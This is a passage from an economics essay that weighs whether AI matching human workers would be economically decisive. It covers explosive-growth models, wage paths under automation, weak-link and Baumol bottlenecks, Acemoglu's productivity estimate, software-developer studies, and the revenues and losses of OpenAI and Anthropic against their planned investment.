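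If d is 1, output rises 2.5-fold with each doubling. The extra output funds more machines and research, so the next doubling takes less time. If scarce land or minerals held d down to 0.6, output would rise only 1.9-fold, which is too little to fund the next doubling at the same pace, and growth would slow. Growth speeds up only if d is above 0.68.

Aghion and colleagues distinguish two kinds of acceleration. If machines make all the goods while technology keeps improving in the ordinary way, the growth rate rises without limit but is finite at every date. If machines do all the research, output can become infinite in a finite time. No economy can produce an infinite amount, so the second result means that growth becomes extremely fast until it hits a limit the model leaves out.

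In their example of automated research, people still make the goods, and growth explodes only if each discovery makes the next one easier. Bloom's estimate implies that each discovery makes the next one harder. On that evidence, automating research alone would not be enough for an explosion, and machines would also have to do much of the ordinary production.

They would not necessarily have to do all of it. Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, give a condition for growth to explode before automation is complete:

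(share of research tasks automated) / [(1 − share of production tasks automated) × (1 − θ)] > 1

Here θ is higher when existing knowledge makes discovery easier. Bloom's estimate implies that 1 − θ is about 3.1. If automation went equally far in research and production, it would have to cover more than about 76% of tasks in both. This result assumes that no inputs are fixed and that more output from automated tasks can fairly easily make up for less from the others. If it can't, the tasks left to people limit growth.

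Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, also assumes that AI does all scientific work but finds no growth explosion. In this model, computing power grows at a constant rate, and output grows at that rate multiplied by 1 + r (in Erdil and Besiroglu's notation). If computing power grew by 20% a year and r were 0.32, output would grow by about 26% a year indefinitely. That growth would be extraordinary by historical standards, but it would not accelerate. The results differ because Restrepo takes the growth of computing power as given, while in the explosive models a richer economy buys more of it and becomes richer still. So the disagreement is largely about whether chip and electricity production could keep speeding up along with the economy.

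It is also unclear whether a large number of AI researchers can make up for limited ability. According to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), the standard model of AI research implies that enough first-year computer science students could do better research than Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT models. The paper calls this implausible and distinguishes the share of research tasks AI can do from the amount of work it does per unit of computing. Increasing the work done per unit of computing is like adding researchers of the same quality.

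In July 2026, Phil Trammell of Epoch AI argued that progress with millions of automated researchers might depend on how well they could divide a problem, coordinate, and combine their results. Nobody has settled how much this matters. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) leaves to future work the task of estimating whether AI research would keep accelerating by itself once its effects on the wider economy are included.

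### Wages as automation nears completion

Faster growth doesn't necessarily mean higher pay. In the worked example, a person's wage equals what one more worker adds to output, about $125,000 today. Once machine workers dominate, the wage falls to about $44,000 if each machine worker costs $50,000, and about $26,000 if each costs $10,000. Cheaper machine workers lead to faster growth but lower wages, at least until better technology raises both.

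Korinek and Suh show how automation could first raise wages and then lower them. In their model, tasks differ in how much computing they require, and machines gradually take over the more demanding ones. Each advance makes the economy richer, which raises the value of the work left to people, but it also crowds the same number of people into fewer tasks. The first effect is stronger early on. In one illustration, where machines have ten times the capacity of the human workforce, total wages climb steeply until machines can do about 80% of tasks, and then fall by about 85%. Once machines can do 91% of tasks, human work is no longer scarce, and people earn only what it would cost to have a machine do the same work. Rising wages early in automation would therefore be poor evidence that wages will keep rising.

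Korinek and Suh also simulate full automation over 20 years. With the paper's parameters, wages rise slightly at first, then collapse to about a third of their starting level before the last tasks are automated. Output growth settles at 18% a year. That figure generously assumes that a dollar of capital yields 50 cents of output a year without any human labour, and that households save 56% of output in the long run. It depends heavily on the saving rate. If households saved only a quarter, as in the worked example, growth would be 2.5%, though they might well save more when returns were so high.

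In another of their scenarios, AI quickly automates a large share of tasks, but a long tail of harder ones remains. Wages collapse there too, then start rising around the ninth year, when there is enough capital to make human work scarce again. Automated research could also raise wages after a collapse, because better technology makes every worker more productive.

Restrepo looks at where wages end up rather than the path they take. "Bottleneck" work, such as producing energy or delivering goods, must expand for the economy to keep growing. "Supplementary" work, perhaps including live performance, is valuable, but growth can continue without more of it. Restrepo assumes that AI can do every kind of work, including physical work by controlling machines, with some finite amount of computing, and that computing power grows without limit. Under these assumptions, machines take on all the bottleneck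 work, though people may still do some of it alongside them.

A person would earn at most the cost of the computing needed to do the same work. If an accountant's yearly work took $30,000 of computing, they could earn up to $30,000, however rich the economy became. Labour's share of income would also shrink towards zero. If computing did nine times as much work as people, for instance, people could receive no more than a tenth of total income.

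Restrepo nevertheless proves that total wages would not fall below their level before AGI. If they did, a group of workers could do better by setting up a zone without AI and producing as they had before. This result is compatible with the wage collapse in Korinek and Suh because the two use different starting points. Restrepo compares the future with an economy in which computers do no work. Korinek and Suh start from one in which machines already do about 61% of tasks and have raised the pay for human work, and workers then lose that extra pay. Restrepo's result also applies only to workers as a group, and it can fail if the zone has to compete with AI firms for land, energy or other scarce resources.

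### How strong the case is

Erdil and Besiroglu examined nine objections to explosive growth and found none decisive. They argue that natural resources could eventually limit growth, but that output could first rise a great deal, because the sunlight reaching Earth carries about a thousand times the energy people use and built-up land covers only about 1.5% of the habitable area. On the speed of construction, they point out that China has sustained growth of around 10% a year, though explosive growth would have to be three times as fast.

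They still gave shortages of land, energy and capital a 10–33% chance of preventing explosive growth. They gave the same odds to several other obstacles, including regulation of AI, automation that takes many decades to spread, and AI that remains too unreliable to use without supervision. Overall, they thought explosive growth this century was about as likely as not if AI could do nearly all work. They also warned against high confidence, because the evidence for the models comes from economies unlike the one they have to describe.

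The case for economically decisive AI is stronger than the case for explosive growth, since even 10% annual growth, sustained in a rich country, would be far outside the historical record. But both depend on AI doing nearly all the work that output requires. *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) finds that automation has raised US growth mainly by shifting tasks from slowly improving people to rapidly improving machines, and that the tasks left to people could keep even very capable AI from causing explosive growth.

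## How the work AI cannot do would limit the gains

The main objection to the claim that human-level AI would be economically decisive is that output depends on many tasks done together, so the slowest one limits the whole. Free and instant architectural drawings don't help a builder who is waiting for an electrician. Economists use the term "weak link" for a task that output depends on and AI cannot do. Their usual example is the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded in 1986 because rubber seals called O-rings had gone brittle in the cold. On this view, the speed of AI progress matters less for growth than whatever else is holding production back, according to the economics blog Conversable Economist (2026).

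### How much output can rise when some work is free

Suppose a firm has 50 designers and 50 assemblers, and each product needs equal amounts of both kinds of work. AI then takes over design at no cost. If the designers leave, output stays the same, because the assemblers were already fully occupied. If the designers all become assemblers, output doubles, but it can't rise any further, however good the AI gets at design.

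When tasks must be done in fixed proportions like this, and AI does a share f of the work for free, output can rise to at most 1/(1 − f) times its old level. Amdahl's law, a version of this rule from computer science, also covers work that gets faster but still takes some time. *AI, Bottlenecks and Reality* (Duraisamy, 2025) gives an example in which speeding up 40% of a job 90-fold makes the whole job only about 65% faster.

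Most production is less rigid than this. The elasticity of substitution is the percentage by which the ratio of two inputs changes when their relative price changes by 1%. If AI work became 10% cheaper compared with human work, and firms responded by using about 3% more AI work per hour of human work, the elasticity would be 0.3. An elasticity of zero means fixed proportions. At one or above, enough of one input can make up for any shortage of the other, so unlimited AI work could raise output without limit. (The production function in the growth example has an elasticity of one between capital and labour.)

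Below one, there is a ceiling. Take an economy where people do all the tasks, and all tasks are alike. If AI then supplies unlimited amounts of a share f of them, and the elasticity is σ, formulas from Jones and Tonetti imply that output can rise to

(1/(1 − f))^(σ/(1 − σ)) times its old level if workers stay in the tasks they already do, or

(1/(1 − f))^(1/(1 − σ)) times if they all move to the remaining tasks.

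| Share of tasks AI does | Fixed proportions, workers stay | Fixed proportions, workers move | Elasticity 0.3, workers stay | Elasticity 0.3, workers move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1× | 2× | 1.3× | 2.7× |
| 90% | 1× | 10× | 2.7× | 27× |
| 99% | 1× | 100× | 7.2× | 720× |

The last few tasks to be automated matter most. If tasks are needed in fixed proportions and displaced workers can change occupation, automating the first half of all tasks doubles the ceiling, while going from 90% to 99% multiplies it by ten. Workers' mobility matters nearly as much. The "move" columns assume that every displaced worker can do the remaining work as well as the people already doing it, which is too optimistic, and the "stay" columns assume that nobody ever changes occupation.

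Jones and Tonetti apply the formula for workers who stay put to the US economy, setting f to each kind of work's share of GDP. Software is about 2% of GDP, so unlimited free software would raise output by about 2% at an elasticity of 0.5, and by less than 1% at 0.3. Cognitive work that people could do remotely might account for a third of GDP. An unlimited amount of it would raise output by 50% at an elasticity of 0.5, and by about 19% at 0.3.

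These figures are low for the long run because they hold everything else constant. If all the displaced cognitive workers moved into the other jobs, the same model would give a gain of 48% instead of 19%. If firms also doubled the buildings and machines in use, output would reach 2.4 times its old level.

Jones and Tonetti chose 0.3 because it is the mean estimate in a large review of studies on capital and labour, though other recent estimates run from 0.4 to 0.7. They also note that computer chips have 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s, yet computers' share of US business income has fallen from about 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0%. If computing could easily replace other inputs, that share should have grown. But people had to operate those computers, and AI that works by itself may be a better substitute.

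### Baumol's cost disease

The weak link limits output more as everything else improves, an effect economists call Baumol's cost disease, after William Baumol. Suppose AI makes the firm's designers ten times as productive instead of replacing them. The firm now needs only nine designers, so it moves the other 41 to assembly, and output rises by 82%. A second tenfold improvement raises output by 9%, and a third by less than 1%. By then nearly everyone works in assembly, so output can grow only as fast as assembly improves.

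As machines make some things cheaper, people spend a smaller share of their money on them and a larger share on care, teaching and repairs, which become relatively expensive. Slow progress in those activities then holds back overall growth more. Jones and Tonetti consider an economy in which AI can never do 5% of tasks, perhaps including running a kindergarten class or looking after a confused patient at night. With an elasticity of substitution between tasks of 0.3, unlimited automation of the other 95% raises output about 3.6-fold if no workers move into the remaining tasks. Growth then falls to the rate at which people get better at those tasks, which they assume is 0.5% a year.

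Potlogea and Ho (2025) reply in *AI and explosive growth redux* that Baumol effects are overrated. In their simulations with Epoch AI's GATE model, world growth can exceed 20% a year when AI has automated only 30% of tasks, and it passes 30% a year when between 50% and 70% of tasks are automated. They then tried harsher assumptions, in which displaced workers could not change tasks, AI developers captured less of the value they created, and investors were unsure how far automation would go. Growth was still 12% a year with 40% of tasks automated, and it became explosive near full automation.

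GATE can produce high growth even if output has a ceiling. The model's default setting corresponds to an elasticity of about 0.6. At that value, automating 30% of tasks could raise output 2.4-fold, according to the formula for mobile workers. An economy that got there in five years would grow by nearly 20% a year and then slow down, unless automation continued. Potlogea and Ho have therefore shown that partial automation could make output rise very fast, but only for as long as AI kept taking over new tasks.

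They do not take GATE's exact numbers literally. They call its default forecast of 23% growth in 2027 extremely unlikely, and acknowledge that the model leaves out robotics and the slow spread of technology through firms. Leaving out robotics is a serious omission here because physical tasks are the most likely to limit the gains.

### How soon the last weak links could go

Jones and Tonetti accept that growth would explode if machines did everything. They disagree with the optimists about how long that would take. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones writes that the large gains come only after machines have taken over the vast majority of weak links.

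To estimate the timing, Jones and Tonetti simulate an economy in which automation produces more output, which pays for more research, which leads to more automation. In one scenario, machines improve at the same pace as they have in US private business since 1950. Growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075, and income per person in 2060 is 13% above its old trend. For the next 75 years, it makes almost no difference whether machines can eventually do every task or only 97% of them.

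In the other scenario, machines throughout the economy improve as fast as they have in the computer industry. Annual growth passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040. Income becomes infinite before 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people. The simulated economy starts at 4.2% annual growth, about twice the actual US rate, so its dates are better read as illustrations than forecasts.

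The historical measurements behind both scenarios are shaky. Jones and Tonetti estimated past automation by asking ChatGPT's research tool which tasks machines had taken over in each industry and when. By that measure, machines did 33% of tasks in 1950 and 81% in 2023. In their main estimate, machines have improved at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people have at theirs. If automation was only half as fast as ChatGPT reported, that minimum drops to 0.1 points.

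Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, objects that the model spreads innovation evenly over all tasks, whereas real firms have a strong incentive to aim it at the bottlenecks. Coey also suggests adding digital workers to the model, much like the machine workers in the growth example. That change is right for AI that can do whole jobs, but only in the jobs it can do. The blogger Bayesian Investor (2026) expects growth of at least 30% by 2040, mainly because they believe automation will come earlier than Jones allows.

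The past record is a reasonable guide if AI continues the gradual automation of one task after another, but a much less useful one if AI becomes able to do most jobs within a few years.

### When physical work is scarce

Kording and Marinescu (2025), in *(Artificial) Intelligence Saturation and the Future of Work*, argue that physical work would limit the gains from AI. They divide production into intelligence work, which people can do remotely, and physical work, which includes surgery and classroom teaching because someone has to be present. AI can expand intelligence work very quickly, but the US stock of physical capital has grown by only about 3% a year, and the population by less than 1%.

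Transformer's *The key detail everyone's getting wrong about AI and the economy* argues that intelligence helps people make better use of physical resources, but that this benefit has a limit. In its example, a cleverer baseball batter would hit more balls, but even an infinitely clever one would miss those out of reach. Likewise, better software can reduce waste in a car factory, but the factory still needs steel.

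The size of the ceiling depends heavily on the elasticity between intelligence and physical work, and on physical work's share of the value of output. Kording and Marinescu use an elasticity of 0.6 and classify 30% of workers as physical. If physical work also made up 30% of the value of output, the formula for workers who don't move between the two kinds of work would give a sixfold increase from unlimited intelligence. Jones and Tonetti's numbers give a 19% increase. Both calculations describe AI that can do all remote work and nothing else, so we can't tell from saturation alone whether such AI would be transformative.

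Some of the evidence that Kording and Marinescu cite is not very informative about AI. For example, they mention that the highest earners do not have the highest measured intelligence, but differences between people are small compared with the possible gap between people and future machines. Their point about information technology is better, because computing became vastly cheaper yet added no more than one percentage point to annual growth at its peak in the 1990s and 2000s.

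The gains from more intelligence would not level off if intelligence could replace physical work easily enough, meaning an elasticity of substitution above one. Video calls that replace business trips are a small example. It is hard to see how the same could happen with food, housing or electricity.

The more promising reply is about robots. A commenter on Kording's newsletter argues that robots today are held back mostly by a lack of intelligence, so very capable AI would soon improve them too. Kording and Marinescu expect slower progress. They report that the average price of an industrial robot fell from over $100,000 in 1995 to about $20,000 in 2025, and that the decline is slowing. But a robot's usefulness also depends on its software. A $20,000 arm that repeats one movement can't replace a plumber, but it might do many more jobs with much better software. If robots could also build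 robots, factories and power stations, physical output would no longer be the fixed quantity that saturation depends on. The robots would still have to be produced in huge numbers, though, and machines can't spread nearly as fast as AI software.

### Dividing research among many AI researchers

Even if AI did all research, progress might not speed up in proportion to the number of AI researchers. Unlike a second identical factory, which doubles output, a second team that writes the same paper adds no knowledge. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, argues that standard growth models allow each extra researcher to contribute less than the last, but wrongly assume that enough researchers could make technology advance at any speed. In Trammell's counterexample, no number of today's engineers could double a robot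 factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they have to design, install and test each improvement before they can build on it.

In AI research, some experiments cannot start until others have produced results. More chips allow more experiments at once, but they do not shorten the time needed for experiments that must run in sequence. Experiments and coordination both depend on the available tools, which limit how many AI researchers can be useful at any given time.

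The pace of progress then depends on how fast those tools improve. If they keep up with the growth in research effort, progress accelerates as the standard models predict. If they improve more slowly, but still faster than technology in general, progress accelerates more gradually. If they improve more slowly still, automation could raise the growth rate without making growth accelerate indefinitely.

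Trammell still thinks automated research would probably cause a technological explosion. AIs doing research can share code and records instantly, and developers might make their thinking more varied than a human team's, although the thinking of today's models is much less varied. Trammell proposes giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same research problem for a fixed time, to find the point at which extra agents stop helping.

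*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) examined whether more researchers can make up for too little computing power to run experiments. Using data from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek for 2014 to 2024, it got opposite answers from two reasonable models. Computing and researchers could replace each other fairly easily in one model, but not in the other, which took account of the growing size of leading AI systems. Two researchers at METR (2026) considered shortages of data, computing and experiments, and found no overwhelming evidence that any of them would stop a long and rapid acceleration in AI capabilities.

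These limits apply to the growth of technology, but AI may be economically decisive even if technology doesn't improve any faster. In the earlier worked example, cheap machine workers produced long-run economic growth of 46% a year with no improvement in technology.

### Remote work or all work

If AI can do only remote work, the objections from Baumol effects, weak links and scarce physical work all apply. They amount to one objection, that work requiring a body eventually limits output. The gain could still be large. A sixfold increase over 20 years would mean growth of about 9.5% a year, well above what rich countries have historically achieved, but that growth would end. A 19% increase over the same period would add less than one percentage point a year, which people might not notice among the economy's ordinary ups and downs.

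If AI and robots can do whole jobs of every kind, most of the objection no longer applies. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that human checking could remain a weak link, but AI that needs much more checking than an employee does not match human job performance. Customers or the law may also require a human judge, nurse or athlete. Jones and Tonetti treat every task as essential, so in their model even a few such jobs would eventually hold back growth. In Restrepo's model, such jobs could instead be supplementary, and if most of them are, they need not limit the rest of the economy. Land, minerals and energy would still be scarce, and research would be just as hard to divide up.

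AI that matches human workers would therefore be economically decisive if it could do nearly all the work that growth depends on, including physical work, and if machine workers and robots were cheap enough for the economy to keep adding them. There would also have to be enough land and energy for output to grow a great deal. Faster research would help but wouldn't be necessary.

AI that matched people only at remote work would more likely bring a large one-off gain. The gain would be larger if remote work made up more of the economy, if it could replace physical work more easily, and if displaced workers could move to the remaining jobs. Slow adoption would spread the gain over more years without reducing its total size. After that, the economy could grow only as fast as the supply of physical work, whether that expanded through more workers, better tools or robots.

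## What AI that falls short of a human worker is worth

To test the premise that present AI can't repay the investment, we need to estimate how much the economy gains from tools that help workers without replacing them, and look at what AI companies earn from those tools today.

### Acemoglu's estimate

The best-known estimate comes from the MIT economist Daron Acemoglu. Acemoglu (2025), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, multiplies the share of the economy's work that AI affects by the average cost saving on that work:

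4.6% × 14.4% ≈ 0.66%

The result is the rise in total factor productivity over ten years, meaning the extra output from the same labour and capital. It comes to less than 0.07% a year. (A draft from April 2024, which Marginal Revolution's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024) quoted, gave 0.71%.)

Both inputs come from earlier research. AI could help with about 20% of work, and about 23% of that would be worth automating within ten years, or 4.6% of all work. Two early experiments, including Noy and Zhang's ChatGPT writing experiment, suggested an average labour saving of 27%. Labour is a little over half of costs, so the saving on total cost is about 14%.

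The method follows from Hulten's theorem. If a bakery spends 5% of its budget on bookkeeping, and bookkeeping becomes 20% cheaper, the bakery's total costs fall by 1%. The same calculation works for a whole economy as long as the changes are small. Economists still use it because it needs only two measurable numbers and because it weights a large gain on one task by that task's share of total costs.

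The method works less well for large changes, when weak links start to limit the gain. It also doesn't suit AI that can do whole jobs, because such AI adds workers to the economy as well as making existing work cheaper. Acemoglu's estimate is also incomplete. As the critique *Contra Acemoglu on AI* points out, his paper lists four ways AI could affect productivity, but the estimate includes only two, automating more tasks and helping people with others. It leaves out entirely new tasks, for example.

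The inputs are also dated. The 20% is from 2023, before AI agents could carry out long pieces of work. The 23% comes from a study of computer vision (AI that interprets images), not language models. The experiments behind the 27% tested early chatbots and assistants. Acemoglu, however, thought the estimate might be too high, because the early evidence came from tasks with clear measures of success, which AI learns most easily. That concern has held up fairly well, since AI is still much better at work that a computer can check.

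### Newer evidence from software

Software developers have used AI more heavily than almost anyone else, so their work is a good place to look for a newer figure. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a software company whose technology chief told engineers in June 2025 to double their output with AI within a year. The company counted pull requests, which are proposed changes to its code. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests.

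The study compares each developer's monthly output before and after they started using AI, adjusting for changes in output among colleagues whose AI use stayed the same. Output rose by only about 12% when a developer started using AI, then kept rising with experience. The company came close to its target in April 2026, ten months after the announcement. Extra working days account for at most a fifth of the gain in output. The share of changes that developers later had to reverse stayed flat.

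But people had to review all that code, and each reviewer handled about twice as many pull requests as before. A growing share of the human reviews were approvals without comment. The company also paid for unlimited use of the tools, which made it an unusually good place for AI to succeed, and even there the gain barely appeared in older parts of the code. He and his colleagues regard their result as closer to an upper bound than an average. They can't determine its exact size because developers chose when to start using AI and how much to use it.

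Developers can double their pull requests without producing twice as much useful software. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on the code-sharing site GitHub, matching each one who adopted an AI tool with a similar developer in the same week a year earlier. Developers using every kind of tool, including agents that work alone, wrote about 17 times as many lines of code. They made 180% more commits (saved sets of changes), but worked on only 50% more projects and published only 30% more releases.

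The weak-link effect probably explains this, with people as the weak link. Demirer and colleagues estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output and the human effort that comes after it, such as reviewing code and preparing a release. Suppose writing code were half the work of a release. If developers stayed in their old tasks, the earlier formula implies that unlimited free code would raise releases by only 26%. If they all moved to the remaining work, releases could rise about 2.5-fold. So some of the missing gain may arrive as firms reorganise.

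The study also looked at four large app marketplaces. The number of new apps grew, but total use of new apps in the first three months after release did not. The extra apps may have been poor, or users may not have found them yet, and the data can't distinguish between these explanations. The study also doesn't cover software that companies write for their own use, which may account for much of the value.

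### The estimate with newer inputs

These studies give two different savings to put into Acemoglu's formula. If developers ship 30% more releases, the labour behind each release falls by 23%, slightly less than Acemoglu's 27%. If pull requests are the better measure, the labour behind each one falls by 50%, which saves about 27% of total cost at the same labour share.

The share of work affected is harder to update. The table therefore shows both Acemoglu's 4.6% and the full 20%, the share that would be affected if AI became worth using for all the work it could help with in 2023. The last column applies each gain to US output of about $30 trillion a year.

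| Share of work affected | Saving on total cost | Gain over ten years | Value per year by the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.6% | 14.4% (Acemoglu) | 0.7% | $200 billion |
| 4.6% | 27% (pull requests) | 1.2% | $370 billion |
| 20% | 14.4% (Acemoglu) | 2.9% | $860 billion |
| 20% | 27% (pull requests) | 5.4% | $1.6 trillion |

The last row is generous, because it assumes that the saving at one unusually favourable software company would apply to a fifth of the economy. Even so, this would add only about half a percentage point a year to growth, which is far from economically decisive. That is still a lot of money, and a technology with a modest effect on growth can support a very large industry.

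Executives expect gains within this range. In *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026), the survey mentioned earlier, about nine in ten executives reported no effect on productivity, but on average they expect AI to raise productivity at their firms by 1.4% over the next three years. That is twice Acemoglu's figure in less than a third of the time. A gain that size across the whole US economy would be worth about $420 billion a year.

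Expectations are weaker evidence than measurements, and executives who have seen no gain so far may be repeating what they have heard about AI. But the lack of gains is less surprising given how little they use it. Although more than two thirds use AI regularly, Yotzov and colleagues found that average use was only 1.5 hours a week. The survey also came out in February 2026, before most of the year's improvement in models.

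National statistics don't settle the matter either. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (November 2026), the economist Jason Furman called the signs of productivity gains from AI "debatable and not large". Even the effect in the third row of the table would be only about 0.3 percentage points a year, which would be hard to distinguish from ordinary changes in productivity.

### Why firms automate part of a task

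AI can be worth paying for even if it does only part of a task, and firms often do best to stop well short of full automation. Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues (2026), in *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration*, attribute this to the rising cost of accuracy. A fairly accurate AI system can be cheap to build, but each further improvement needs more data and computing than the last. A sensible firm keeps improving its system until the next step would cost more than the labour it saves, then leaves the remaining work to people.

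Suppose a firm spends $100,000 a year on people who inspect photographs of its products for defects. The table shows invented costs for AI that does increasing shares of this work, and what the firm saves if it pays the full cost or splits it equally with others.

| Work AI takes over | Yearly cost of the AI | Net saving, one firm pays | Net saving, 10 firms share | Net saving, 100 firms share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
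| 50% | $10,000 | $40,000 | $49,000 | $49,900 |
| 80% | $25,000 | $55,000 | $77,500 | $79,750 |
| 95% | $60,000 | $35,000 | $89,000 | $94,400 |
| 100% | $150,000 | −$50,000 | $85,000 | $98,500 |

A firm on its own should automate 80% of the inspection, because automating the rest would save another $20,000 of labour but cost another $125,000. With ten firms sharing, the best choice is to automate 95%, and with 100 it is to automate all of it.

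Li and colleagues applied their model to 420 tasks in 263 occupations that involve interpreting images, and asked 3,778 people who knew the work how accurate a system would have to be. For firms acting alone, automation made sense for about 11% of the pay for these tasks, and most of the saving came from partial automation. The share rose sharply when an AI service could spread its costs over the whole economy.

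They conclude that partial automation will often be the best arrangement in the long run, not just a stage on the way to full automation. That seems too strong as a prediction about language models. A few companies already sell the same models to a very large number of firms, which puts their customers nearer the right-hand side of the table, and falling prices have the same effect. Their explanation of present behaviour is more convincing, because most firms still have to adapt AI to their own records and rules at their own expense.

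The case for investing before AI matches human workers depends on how much of the value comes early. In the example, AI that does 80% of the inspection delivers 80% of the labour saving at a sixth of the cost of a complete replacement. The firm gets that saving only if it can tell which photographs to send to a person, so that nobody has to check every one.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic earn

OpenAI and Anthropic sell little besides AI, so their accounts show what customers will pay for it more clearly than the hyperscalers' accounts do. *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (Dina, 2026) gives OpenAI's results for the third quarter of 2026, which reached the press through investors. Anthropic published its own results in October and November, in the documents for its stock-market listing. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan,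 2026) summarises the later figures.

| | OpenAI, Q2 2026 | OpenAI, Q3 2026 | Anthropic, Q2 2026 | Anthropic, Q3 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $6.7 billion | $10 billion | $11.6 billion | $17 billion |
| Growth on the previous quarter | 18% | almost 50% | 144% | 47% |
| Adjusted operating margin | −150% | −109% | 19% | 15% |

The adjusted margin is operating profit as a share of revenue, after each company leaves out certain costs. OpenAI leaves out the shares it gives to staff, which cost $2.6 billion in the third quarter according to a Chinese financial site (金融界's *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026)). Including that cost raises its adjusted loss from $10.9 billion to about $13.5 billion. The revenue figures are not quite comparable either, because Anthropic counts the full value of sales through its cloud partners, while OpenAI counts only its own share of some such sales.

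OpenAI's losses are shrinking relative to its revenue, but slowly. It lost $1.50 for each dollar of revenue in the second quarter and $1.09 in the third, though its total loss rose. Its annualized revenue was about $50 billion at the end of September. Fortune, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported in December that the figure was about the same at the end of November. Two flat months are too few to establish a trend, but they are a concern for a company that needs rapid growth.

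Anthropic is in a much better position. Its revenue in the first half of 2026 was $16.3 billion, up from about $1.2 billion a year earlier. According to *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026), the company took in less than 70 cents for every dollar it spent on computing in late 2025, and $2.08 by the second quarter of 2026. Its operations generated $3.9 billion of cash in six months, and the number of business customers paying over $100,000 a year rose from 950 to 11,900 in roughly a year.

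The third quarter was weaker. Operating expenses rose from $10.6 billion to $17.5 billion, and an operating profit of $974 million became a loss of $567 million. Anthropic mainly blames the high price of computing on short contracts, along with $2 billion of charges for matching its employees' donations. The much larger net loss, $23.3 billion, is a poor measure of the business's performance, because most of it is an accounting charge recorded when notes that investors can exchange for Anthropic's shares became more valuable.

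Together the two companies took in about $27 billion in the quarter, an annual rate of $108 billion. If both kept growing by 47% a quarter, that rate would reach about $500 billion within a year. OpenAI's autumn results make that look unlikely, but the calculation shows why investors care so much about small changes in growth.

Adding this revenue to the hyperscalers' AI revenue would count much of it twice, because it is spent on their services. In 2025 OpenAI had revenue of $13.07 billion and costs of $34 billion, and close to half of those costs went to Microsoft, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. OpenAI therefore paid Microsoft more than it received from all its customers, and investors made up the difference. Microsoft can count those payments as cloud revenue, but they will continue only as long as OpenAI's customers or investors fund them.

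### What lesser AI could repay

Anthropic's results are the best evidence that AI can repay an investment without being able to replace a worker. Its customers already pay enough to cover the rent on its computing and most of its other costs, and they are mostly buying help for people who still have jobs. In the second quarter, its computing spending ran at about $22 billion a year. Under the earlier chip example's assumptions (five years of use and a 10% return), rent of that size could pay for about $85 billion of equipment, before electricity and other running costs.

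Other uses could add to this. *OpenAI季度营收首次达到100亿美元* (金融界, 2026) reports that OpenAI has over 100 million paying users, and it can show advertisements to the people who don't pay. Its advertising business is still small, at about $1 billion a year in August, according to *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses* (Landymore, 2026). An established advertising company may not need to sell AI to profit from it. If better AI made its advertisements 5% more effective, a company with $200 billion of advertising revenue might earn another $10 billion a year from its existing customers. Cloud companies can also gain when AI leads customers to move more of their data and software to them. These gains rarely appear as AI revenue, so comparisons of spending with AI sales leave them out.

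All this could support an industry that invests perhaps $100 billion or $200 billion a year. But the five largest firms are spending nearly $800 billion in 2026, which is much harder to justify with AI that falls short of a human worker. Coding tools are among the most successful products of such AI, but software is only about 2% of US output, or roughly $600 billion a year, and tools for making software can't earn more than the software is worth. Cheaper software could make that market much bigger, but there is no sign of that in the app marketplaces so far.

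Anthropic's commitments show the same gap within one company. It has agreed to spend $895.4 billion, mostly on computing, or about 13 years of revenue at the third-quarter rate. AP's *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026) puts the part due within 12 months at $70 billion, slightly more than a year's revenue at that rate. Anthropic can afford the $70 billion, since it had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September. But it can't honour the whole amount without becoming several times larger, and at least $441 billion of its contracts can't be cancelled.

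Anthropic also does not plan to stay with present-day AI. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the filing as a plan to have AI improve AI, and reports Anthropic's claim that it will lose to its rivals if it doesn't do this. That claim is partly about competition. A company with a profitable product today could still need a better one next year because its rivals will have one.

So today's AI, used as firms use it now, can't repay the planned spending, but AI might do so before it matches human workers. In the last two rows of the table based on Acemoglu's method, AI makes a fifth of work somewhat cheaper, leaves people in their jobs, and is worth $860 billion to $1.6 trillion a year in the United States alone. Sales in other countries would add to this. For that to repay the planned investment, AI companies and data centre owners would have to keep a large share of the value,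 and most of the gains would have to arrive in a few years instead of ten.

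## How much revenue the investment needs

Whether AI could repay the investment before it matches human workers depends on how much revenue the equipment must generate. Economists calculate this from the user cost of capital, the amount an asset must earn each year to cover its loss of value and the return its owners require.

### The user cost of capital

Suppose a firm buys a machine for C dollars, uses it for a year and could then sell it for C − D, where D is the value it has lost. If the machine earns R during the year and investors require a return of r, the net present value is

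NPV = −C + (R + C − D)/(1 + r)

This is zero when

R = rC + D

This value of R is the user cost. A $100 machine that loses $20 of its value in a year must earn $30 that year to give investors a 10% return. The rule also holds for a machine the firm keeps, and a machine that earns exactly its user cost every year has a net present value of zero over its whole life.

Revenue has to cover electricity, staff and other running costs as well. If those costs leave a share m of revenue, then

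break-even revenue = (rC + D)/m

With half of revenue left over, the $100 machine needs sales of $60.

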